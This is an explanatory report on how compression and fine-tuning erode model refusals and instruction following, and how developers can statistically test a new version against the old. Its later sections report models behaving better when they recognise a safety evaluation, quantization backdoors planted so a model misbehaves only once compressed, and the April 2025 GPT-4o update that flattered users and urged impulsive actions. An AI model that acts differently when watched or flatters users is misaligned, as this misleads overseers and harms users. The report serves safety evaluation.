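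Kadadekar's quality metrics mostly measure text similarity. BERTScore estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text, ROUGE-L measures how many words the two share in the same order, and a third metric scores coherence. The study included MMLU and another knowledge test only as side checks. The nine cases therefore show that text similarity can hold or rise while refusals fall sharply, which is not quite the same as showing that knowledge accuracy holds. A rise of 8 points is also a change, and a careful developer might have investigated it.

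Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the versions of each model. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation for some models and a negative one for others. With BERTScore and refusals, for example, the correlation was positive for three models and negative for three. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each correlation rests on a handful of versions and the 36 pairings use the same six models. Chance alone would usually give a mixture of signs if quality and safety were unrelated. Still, nobody could use these data to write a single rule for predicting refusals from quality.

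It isn't clear why the refusals disappeared. The models' refusal directions barely moved, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means no change) in every quantized version examined. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but the gap was no larger in the versions with hidden failures.

The largest models in the study have about 7 billion weights. Among the AWQ and GPTQ versions in the table, refusals fall less as models get larger, dropping by more than 60 points at 1 billion weights but by only 12 to 16 at 7 billion. Larger models may therefore lose less, but a few small models are not enough evidence to be sure. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) even found that when compression impaired models' ability to retrieve information, larger models made up for a smaller share of the damage.

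### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models are expensive to run because they write long reasoning before answering, and developers have found ways to shorten it. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with shortened reasoning to the originals. They tested the models on MMLU-ProX, a version of MMLU-Pro in 29 languages, and on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. For HarmBench, the table shows the share of responses that a judge model classified as safe.

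| Original model | Method | HarmBench | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | L1 (reinforcement learning) | 68.8% → 58.8% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | "Be concise." in the system prompt | 68.8% → 63.0% | 65.9% → 69.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | O1-Pruner (fine-tuning) | 64.2% → 54.2% | 61.3% → 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | Training on shorter, better answers | 71.5% → 82.2% | 40.7% → 45.0% |

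The L1 version of Qwen3 8B gave about 40 more unsafe responses than the original while its knowledge score rose. The second row shows a fall of 5.8 points with no change to the weights, although a fall of that size could be chance. The last row shows that a model's reasoning can be shortened without making it less safe. Zeng and colleagues trained that model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was both shorter and better. The same training lowered Qwen3 8B's HarmBench score by 3.8 points, so it isn't a reliable fix.

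They suggest that shortening may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or remove the space in which it would have noticed that a request was harmful. They didn't test either explanation.

Their combined score for safety and efficiency shows how easily a developer could overlook such a loss. It is

E = (new safety score / old safety score)² × √(old length / new length)

where a result above 1 counts as a net benefit. For QwQ 32B Preview, the average length fell from 1,718 tokens to 847, so E = (54.2/64.2)² × √(1,718/847), or about 1.02. The shortened model's gain in speed outweighs a 10-point loss of safety. Zeng and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the change in the raw score as well.

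### Removing experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to be loaded. To reduce memory use, developers delete some experts or merge similar ones.

Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, compressed a Qwen3 and a Gemma 4 model, keeping between 50% and 75% of the expert weights. They then tried to repair the damage by briefly training the models on 1,024 pieces of ordinary web text. The table gives averages over 12 combinations of model, method and size.

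| | Original | Compressed | Compressed, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 benchmarks | 48.4% | 39.0% | 41.8% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | 50.8% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

The repair recovered about 30% of the lost benchmark performance, but the models got worse at following instructions and regained dangerous knowledge. This fits the earlier fine-tuning experiments, since training on web text rewards a model for predicting words, not for following instructions. Hyeon and Do didn't test refusals, so it is unknown whether the repaired models were more likely to reveal the dangerous knowledge.

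Some developers of compression methods do test safety. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026) included safety, bias and ethics in the tests of their method for removing experts. Their main result is that, with half the model removed, their method's average retention is up to 10.61% better than that of rival methods. Such an average can hide a large loss in one area, as Minitron-Depth showed.

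### Which abilities go first

*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B at increasing levels of pruning. With 30% of the model removed, its IFEval score fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning scores declined more gradually, and both were still over half their original level with 50% removed. The paper suggests that pruned models get many questions wrong because they fail to answer in the expected form. It also suggests that developers could include instruction-following examples when they retrain a pruned model.

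Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, profiled the abilities of more than 35 quantized and pruned versions of six models with up to 70 billion weights. They left out distillation because it changes too many other things. On IFEval, the compressed models retained more of their ability to follow single instructions than of their ability to follow every instruction in a prompt. Ning and colleagues conclude that compressed models lose the ability to coordinate instructions before they lose the ability to recognize each one.

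Simple arithmetic could produce the same gap. Suppose a model follows each instruction 90% of the time before compression and 80% afterwards, and its failures are independent. It retains 80/90, or 89%, of its score on single instructions. On prompts with two instructions, its success rate falls from 81% to 64%, so it retains only 79%. This drop still matters to users, who usually want all their instructions followed, but it need not mean that compression damaged a separate ability to coordinate instructions.

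Ning and colleagues also found that broad academic knowledge survived better than knowledge of particular characters and people, especially after pruning. A paper could therefore report a good score on a broad exam for a model that had lost many rarer facts. But Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, cite a study of eleven compression methods in which knowledge of obscure subjects survived better than knowledge of popular ones.

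Compression can also damage knowledge before other abilities. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* cites two earlier studies that found losses on knowledge-intensive tasks. Wang and Bagci cite another in which pruning damaged recall of facts before the ability to use information in the prompt. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) cites a 2025 study of pruned Llama 3.2 models titled *Fragile knowledge, robust instruction-following*, which is the reverse of the pattern in Minitron-Depth.

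Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways and found that abilities tested with short answers failed in much the same order under pruning and quantization. The order didn't hold for longer tasks, and under GPTQ it didn't carry over from one model to another. Developers therefore can't assume that instruction following will fail first or last in their model.

### Versions that kept their refusals

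Many compressed models refuse about as often as the originals. Kadadekar tested 22 GGUF versions at the four mildest levels of compression, from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M. By the judge model's labels, no version's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points, although the study rejected one version based on other checks. Q4_K_M stores weights in roughly four bits, as AWQ and GPTQ do, so the number of bits doesn't determine the damage.

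The quantization method alone doesn't determine whether a model keeps its refusals. AWQ removed most of Llama 3.2 1B's refusals, but when von Rad and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests stayed at 87% and the IFBench score didn't change. A larger study from 2025, summarised in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), found that no method was consistently the safest. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization can weaken refusals or unintentionally strengthen them, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes improves a model's trustworthiness.

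This evidence makes it unreasonable to assume that a quantized model is unsafe, but it covers only models that nobody had tampered with. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* also cites research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. A company that downloads such a model and tests it before quantizing it would find nothing wrong.

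### Damage that looks like safety

In the results of von Rad and colleagues, three compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B have a safety retention above 100, with a maximum of 101.90. Differences this small are probably noise. The two pruned versions also exceed 100 because the measure averages three safety scores. The version pruned with Wanda to half its weights refused only 77.9% of harmful requests, down from 87.0%, but its other two safety scores rose enough to bring its retention to 100.67.

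A model that hardly works can also have high safety retention. Wanda has a stricter setting that removes exactly two of every four weights. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.57% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and solved 4.4% of GSM8K problems. Its safety retention was still 95.70. It refused far fewer harmful requests than the original (59.5%), but its jailbreak score rose from 87.0 to 91.0. A model this damaged may give a harmless answer to a jailbreak because it can't write a useful one.

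Zeng and colleagues had the same problem with AgentHarm, a test in which a model uses tools to carry out harmful tasks. Small models often completed almost none of the tasks because they weren't capable enough, so the researchers excluded those models from the results. Qwen3 8B was capable enough, and its score on the harmful tasks rose from 55.5% to 61.7% after L1 shortened its reasoning.

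## How to tell whether a new version has become less safe or less obedient

A developer who fine-tunes or compresses a model usually still has the original, and can give both versions the same tests. This is much more informative than comparing the new version's refusal rate with a published figure for the old one, because that figure may come from different prompts, settings or labels.

### Setting up the comparison

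The developer needs four sets of prompts: knowledge questions, harmful requests, harmless requests on similar subjects, and ordinary requests with instructions to follow. It should finalize all four before seeing any results, so that nobody is tempted to drop a set with bad results.

Both versions need the same system prompt, sampling settings, length limit, filters and software. Software can change scores a lot. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared compressed models with their originals on standard accuracy tests. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model with another program, so a bug in the first program probably caused most of it.

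The same judge model should label both versions' answers, with no indication of which version produced each one. If the developer has switched judges since testing the old version, the new judge has to relabel the old answers too.

It also helps to run the old version twice to see how many answers change anyway, since a few changed answers don't show that a new version is worse. When Kübler and colleagues repeated a test of Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Up to 2.8% changed when they used different hardware or software. They had switched off random sampling, but tiny rounding errors can still add up and change a word.

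Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| What the model should do | Prompts | Old version | New version | Changed for the worse | Changed for the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer knowledge questions correctly | 12,000 | 70% | 73% | 420 | 780 |
| Refuse harmful requests | 400 | 95% | 91% | 22 | 6 |
| Answer harmless requests | 400 | 85% | 90% | 6 | 26 |
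| Follow every instruction | 541 | 80% | 76% | 49 | 27 |

The new version fulfils 36 harmful requests, up from 20 for the old one, and follows instructions less often. A developer who looked only at the average of the four percentages would miss both changes, because it is 82.5 for both versions.

Adding up the changed answers would be even more misleading. Across the four tests, 497 answers got worse and 839 got better, mostly because the knowledge test has 30 times as many prompts as the refusal test. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling answers worked best for detecting damage that affects every test, but that a statistical test of the largest drop worked better when the damage affects only one. This statistical test finds the measure with the strongest evidence of a decline, then simulates how often chance would produce evidence that strong in any of the measures. Without the simulation,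 a developer who checks four independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have about a 19% risk of at least one.

### Counting the answers that changed

The refusal results in the table break down like this:

| | New version refuses | New version complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 358 | 22 |
| Old version complies | 6 | 14 |

On 372 of the 400 prompts both versions did the same thing, so those prompts don't favour either version. The evidence comes from the other 28. If the two versions were equally safe overall, a changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the 28 changes would split roughly 14 to 14. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

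(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 6)² / 28 ≈ 9.1

where b is the number of changes to compliance and c the number of changes to refusal. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 9.1 or more about 0.25% of the time. The developer therefore has strong evidence that the new version refuses less.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which can't be determined from the totals of 380 and 364 refusals. Refusals would fall from 380 to 364 if 16 answers changed to compliance and none to refusal, which gives a statistic of 16, or if 36 changed to compliance and 20 to refusal, which gives 4.6.

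A researcher who has only the totals has to treat them as if the two versions had answered separate sets of prompts. Some of the difference could then come from one set being harder, which is impossible when both versions answer the same prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in refusals therefore widens from 1.4–6.6 points to 0.5–7.5 points. For instruction following, McNemar's statistic is (49 − 27)²/76, or 6.4, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 1% of the time. With only the totals, chance would produce a gap of at least 4 points about 11% of the time, and most researchers would dismiss it.

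The changed answers are also few enough to read. If 15 of the 22 new failures concern fraud, the developer knows what to fix. The developer might also find that the judge mislabelled some answers, or that the 22 failures concern poisons while the six new refusals concern insults, in which case subtracting the refusals from the failures makes little sense.

A small difference in accuracy can hide many changed answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a variant of it. The share of answers that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

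### The same training can give different results

McNemar's test can show that a particular new version refuses less than the old one, but not that the training method would have the same effect again, because a second training run would produce a different model.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much results vary between runs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general collections of questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing everything related to safety. Each collection had 14,624 examples. They trained each model on each collection five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. With some further runs, this gave 150 versions, which they tested on the 440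 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

In every combination of model and data, the model fulfilled more harmful requests after training than before, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four passes through the Dolly dataset fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A researcher who trained one model normally and another with a new safety method could get a 9-point improvement from the seed alone.

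Some of that difference came from sampling. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Fraser and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for these answers. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, the same fine-tuned Llama produced a rebuke to the user in one run and a xenophobic attack on the students in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of harmful requests that the Llama versions fulfilled, but had no clear effect on Mistral.

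Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions raised harmful compliance much less, so new content in the training data probably did more damage than the training process itself. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much safety training a model loses, because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to their pre-trained versions.

A developer that wants to release a particular model should test it several times at every temperature users can choose. To claim that a training method preserves refusals, the developer has to train several models with different seeds and compare their results. Adding more test prompts can't replace the extra training runs.

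### The test, the judge and the stage of training

A year later, a team that included three of the same researchers varied the measurement as well as the training in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026). They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Four of these had answers that a program could check, so the team could also measure how well each model had learned its task. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3 labelled whether each answer was harmful, and SORRY-Bench's own judge labelled whether it complied with the request.

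The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of clearly malicious requests from the BeaverTails collection.

The choice of judge could also affect whether a new version appears less safe. As training on Alpaca continued, Llama Guard classified fewer of Llama 3.2 1B's answers as harmful, while the model's compliance rate rose overall. Both results could be right, since a model can comply with a request and still write something harmless.

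Llama Guard made a more serious mistake with models trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Some of these models began to answer everything in that format, replying to harmful requests with a single letter or "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. For Qwen3 4B, the harmful rate appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The model had partly lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a fault, but a one-letter reply doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside any safety score.

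The results also depended on how long training had run. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common, while accuracy on the task kept improving. A researcher who stopped after one pass might find a loss of safety that would be mostly gone in the version a developer would use.

The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. SafeLoRA adjusts fine-tuned weights to protect safety training. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the new task and the share of its answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful.

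| Version | Maths: accuracy | Maths: harmful answers | Science: accuracy | Science: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 5.1% | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |

In maths, the safest SafeLoRA version had hardly learned the task, so its low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that the method can protect a useful model. The most accurate version is better evidence, because it was nearly as good at maths as the ordinary model and gave less than half as many harmful answers. In science, SafeLoRA's safest version looks slightly safer than ordinary fine-tuning, but its most accurate version looks nearly twice as harmful.

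Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should first train each model to the level of skill someone would want, and compare safety at that level. This is good advice, but a developer should also test the version it picks again on fresh prompts. Each row for a fine-tuned model shows the best of 20 versions, and some of the safest version's score will be due to luck.

### Deciding how much loss to accept

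Finding no significant difference with McNemar's test doesn't show that a new version is as safe as the old one, because a small test set would miss all but the largest losses in safety.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, found that models with one set of instructions failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 without those instructions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate ran from a decrease of 0.6 percentage points to an increase of 15.7. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about whether the instructions made the models less safe.

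To show that a new version is not meaningfully less safe than the old one, the developer has to decide before the test how large a loss of safety it would tolerate. It then computes a confidence interval for the actual loss and checks whether the whole interval is below that limit. Medical researchers use the same method, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a cheaper drug is not meaningfully worse than the standard one.

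Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points and the developer tests 2,000 harmful requests. Thirty answers change to compliance and 22 to refusal, a net loss of 8, or 0.4 points. The standard error of the loss is approximately

√(b + c) / n = √52 / 2,000 ≈ 0.36 points

The upper 95% limit on the loss is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.36, or about 1.0 points. This is below the developer's limit of 2, so the developer can say that refusals on requests like these fell by less than 2 points. In the earlier example with 400 requests, the loss was 4 points with an upper limit of about 6, so that version fails.

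If the interval includes the limit, the result is undecided, and the developer needs more prompts. It can estimate the number beforehand. Singh gives a formula that assumes no true loss and aims for an 80% chance of passing:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

where d is the share of answers that change and m is the tolerated loss. If 7% of answers change, as in the example with 400 requests, a limit of 2 points requires about 1,080 prompts and a limit of 1 point about 4,330. For the instruction-following test IFEval, Singh estimates that a typical comparison with a 2-point limit needs 800 prompts. IFEval has only 541, so on its own it is usually too small. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a limit in advance.

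The limit should depend on the consequences. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests how the programs built around a model affect its safety, uses 2 points as the smallest difference likely to affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of its 12 comparisons on individual tests met that standard. But a 2-point loss doubles the number of harmful answers if the old model refused 98% of requests, and raises it by less than a tenth if the old model refused 70%. For requests about weapons, even a loss of a tenth of a point may be too much. Kadadekar's 10-point threshold for a hidden failure was meant to find large losses and would be far too high for a release limit.

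A loss can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. With enough prompts, a developer can detect a drop of a fifth of a point and may reasonably decide that it doesn't matter for a low-risk product.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose the new version refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were p, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be

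(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, a test of that size with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For other test sizes with no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 10 in a million, the developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a harmful answer.

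Zero failures are still good evidence against common problems, but weaker evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strong this evidence is for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get a perfect result as one that fails 1% of the time, but a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to get one as a model that fails 0.1% of the time.

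Two versions can both get a perfect score on a test even if the new one fails more often. If the old version fails once in 10,000 requests and the new one once in 1,000, the old one has a 97% chance of passing a 300-prompt test and the new one has a 74% chance. Most of the time, the developer would see two perfect scores and miss a tenfold increase in the failure rate.

For rare harms, a better attack can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of testers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team would multiply the odds that a model is safe by nine. If a team broke both kinds equally often, its failure would provide no evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

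All these calculations apply to requests like those in the test, and test prompts are rarely a random sample of what users ask. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories, while real users may ask about fraud a thousand times as often as about terrorism. Users also disguise their requests and try again after a refusal. Many tests contain several wordings of the same request, so 300 prompts may provide far fewer than 300 independent trials. A developer can get closer to real use by sampling its users' conversations, as Yuan and colleagues did at OpenAI, but a new product has no conversations to sample.

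### When test prompts leak into training

Most safety tests are public, and their prompts can end up in a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new tests into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes the tests hard to exclude from later training.

Developers can also include test items in training data by accident. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a program that detects unsafe text in Polish, compared the program's training data with six public safety tests. That data contained the test portions of one, PL-Guard, and 149 of the 1,000 items in another. The developers dropped those 149 items and reported results on only four of the six tests. The comparison looked for exact matches, so it would miss reworded or translated items.

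Leaked test questions can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on a mixture that included three copies of six reasoning tests. The model averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar amount of clean data.

A leaked test distorts a comparison between two versions most when only the new version has trained on it. The new version might then refuse the 400 requests in the test but fulfil others like them. A leak that affects both versions equally is less of a problem, but it could still hide a loss of safety if memorised refusals survive fine-tuning better than refusals of unfamiliar requests. The developer can check by writing new harmful requests, keeping them private, and seeing whether the two versions differ by as much on those as on the original test.

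### When models recognise a test

Fresh prompts don't help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test, such as XSTest or IFEval, or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family, the newest model did best.

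This shows what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models think about it unprompted, or whether doing so changes how they act.

There is evidence that models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added a note to each prompt telling the model that it was in a formal safety evaluation. Across four open-weight models, refusals of harmful requests rose by 10.6 points in English and an average of 14.4 points in five Indian languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose too, but much less. Even a note that an AI safety team would review the conversation raised harmful refusals by 4.6 points more than a note about ordinary quality checks.

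Real tests are seldom as obvious, so the effect may be smaller in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

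If the new version detected the test and the old one didn't, a shift of 10 points would more than hide the 4-point loss in the example with 400 requests. A developer can check for this by running both versions with and without a note like the one Garg and colleagues used. If the note makes the old version refuse much more often but hardly affects the new one, the new version may already be treating the plain prompts as a test. It could also be refusing almost everything it would ever refuse, so the developer would need prompts from real conversations to tell which explanation is right.

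## What developers publish and what their evidence supports

A developer that runs all these comparisons may still publish none of them. If a new model comes out without a refusal rate, an outsider can't tell whether the developer never measured it or kept the result private. Sometimes a result is public but lacks necessary details, such as which model it belongs to. A buyer has no usable number in any of these cases. If the model was never tested, someone has to run a new test. Otherwise, the developer only has to release the results or details it already has.

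Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its test results. On 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", a statement Fortune had first received a week earlier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had committed to disclosing what its models can do, where they fall short and how it had assessed their risks. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had published the safety document for Deep Research weeks after releasing the model.

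In July 2025, the Chinese research institute CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute's tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but most of the reported results are anonymous. Such results are of little use to outsiders, since a company choosing between two of these models cannot tell from them whether either has serious weaknesses.

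### Safety results from nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study, reports that SemiAnalysis found a safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of these results, covering 1.1% of all releases, were available by launch.

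SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. By subtraction, another 13 had some disclosure but no result that it could match to a model, and 22 had a matched result that appeared only after launch. The count doesn't show how many releases went untested, because the companies may have tested many of the 813 privately.

The share also depends on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each in less than six years, so many were probably different sizes or variants of the same model. A company that published thorough tests of its main model and nothing about nine smaller variants would have a rate of 10%. That is harsh but partly fair, because a compressed or fine-tuned variant can refuse much less than the original. The count also includes models from 2021 and 2022, before tests such as XSTest existed. A breakdown by year would show whether publication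 has improved.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures can't show whether American and European developers publish more than Chinese ones. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists at least ten cards published or updated between 21 July and 5 November 2026, which suggests that cards are now routine there. But the list omits any release without a card, and a card need not include a refusal rate. A fair comparison would require listing every release by the American and European companies and applying SemiAnalysis's matching rule to each.

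### What the Intelligence Index counts

Headline rankings don't fill the gap. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 27 October 2026, gives no weight to refusals or to any dedicated test of instruction following:

| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that end in finished files | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in online business software | 5% |
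| GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDF documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source code | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall of facts (10%) and not making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert academic questions | 10% |
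| No test included | Refusal of harmful requests | 0% |
| No test included | Instruction following on its own | 0% |

Following instructions still affects the score indirectly. A model gets credit for a GDP.pdf task only if its answer meets every criterion, and a code change in FrontierCode scores zero if it fails any blocking check. But a low score on either test could come from a lack of skill or from ignoring an instruction, and the Index doesn't separate the two.

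AutomationBench-AA, the test that gives no credit when a model violates a guardrail, counts for 5% of the Index, so it has little effect on the total. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score on it, 78%. If repeated violations cut that to 58%, the model's Index score would fall by one point, which is the gap between the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. A model could also begin to fulfil every harmful request it received in chat without changing its Index score.

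The omission is not a fault, because Artificial Analysis presents the Index as a measure of capability, not overall quality, and warns that it may not apply to every use. The company also now publishes a separate Safety Index. A buyer or a developer's marketing department would be wrong to treat first place on the capability ranking as evidence that a model is the best choice for customers.

An Index score measures a model's capability at only one effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort. The low setting costs about a tenth as much, so many customers may choose it. Because the length of a model's reasoning can also affect its safety, developers should report the effort setting with every refusal rate. Otherwise, a customer might combine a capability score from one setting with a refusal rate from another, even though no single setting would have both.

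### A behaviour that OpenAI did not test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI then publicly acknowledged a gap in its testing, which developers seldom do. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

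OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

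The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Test sets for skills such as maths and coding, and for personality and general usefulness, gave generally good results.
- Safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

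No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified delaying the launch. It launched because users had reacted well, a decision it later said was wrong.

A refusal test would probably have missed the problem too. If a user describes a plan to quit a job that evening and asks for an opinion, the request is harmless, so the test would count an enthusiastic answer as correct. An instruction-following test would check only whether the answer met constraints such as a word limit. Developers therefore can't assume that tests of knowledge, refusals and instruction following together cover everything that matters.

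Adding more users to the A/B test would not have helped much either. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. The expert testers were more useful here because their judgement was not part of the new reward.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when users like the model. It also promised to announce smaller updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

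OpenAI's account is candid about the process but contains no figures for how much more sycophantic the new version was. Outsiders can't use it to judge the size of the decline or whether the restored version was good enough.

### A decline that Google measured

Google was developing Gemini 2.5 Flash at about the same time, and its tests did detect a decline. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares an April preview and the final version with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. An increase in the first three rows of the table means that more answers broke Google's safety policies, while an increase in the last two is an improvement.

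| Automated test | April preview | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in answers to text | +4.1% | +8.7% |
| Violations across several languages | −0.49% | +1.55% |
| Violations in answers about images | +9.6% | +12.9% |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1% | +12.7% |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1% | +33.5% |

Press reports in spring 2025 cited the preview's figures of 4.1% and 9.6%. On the same tests, the final version differed more from the old model than the preview did, for both text and images.

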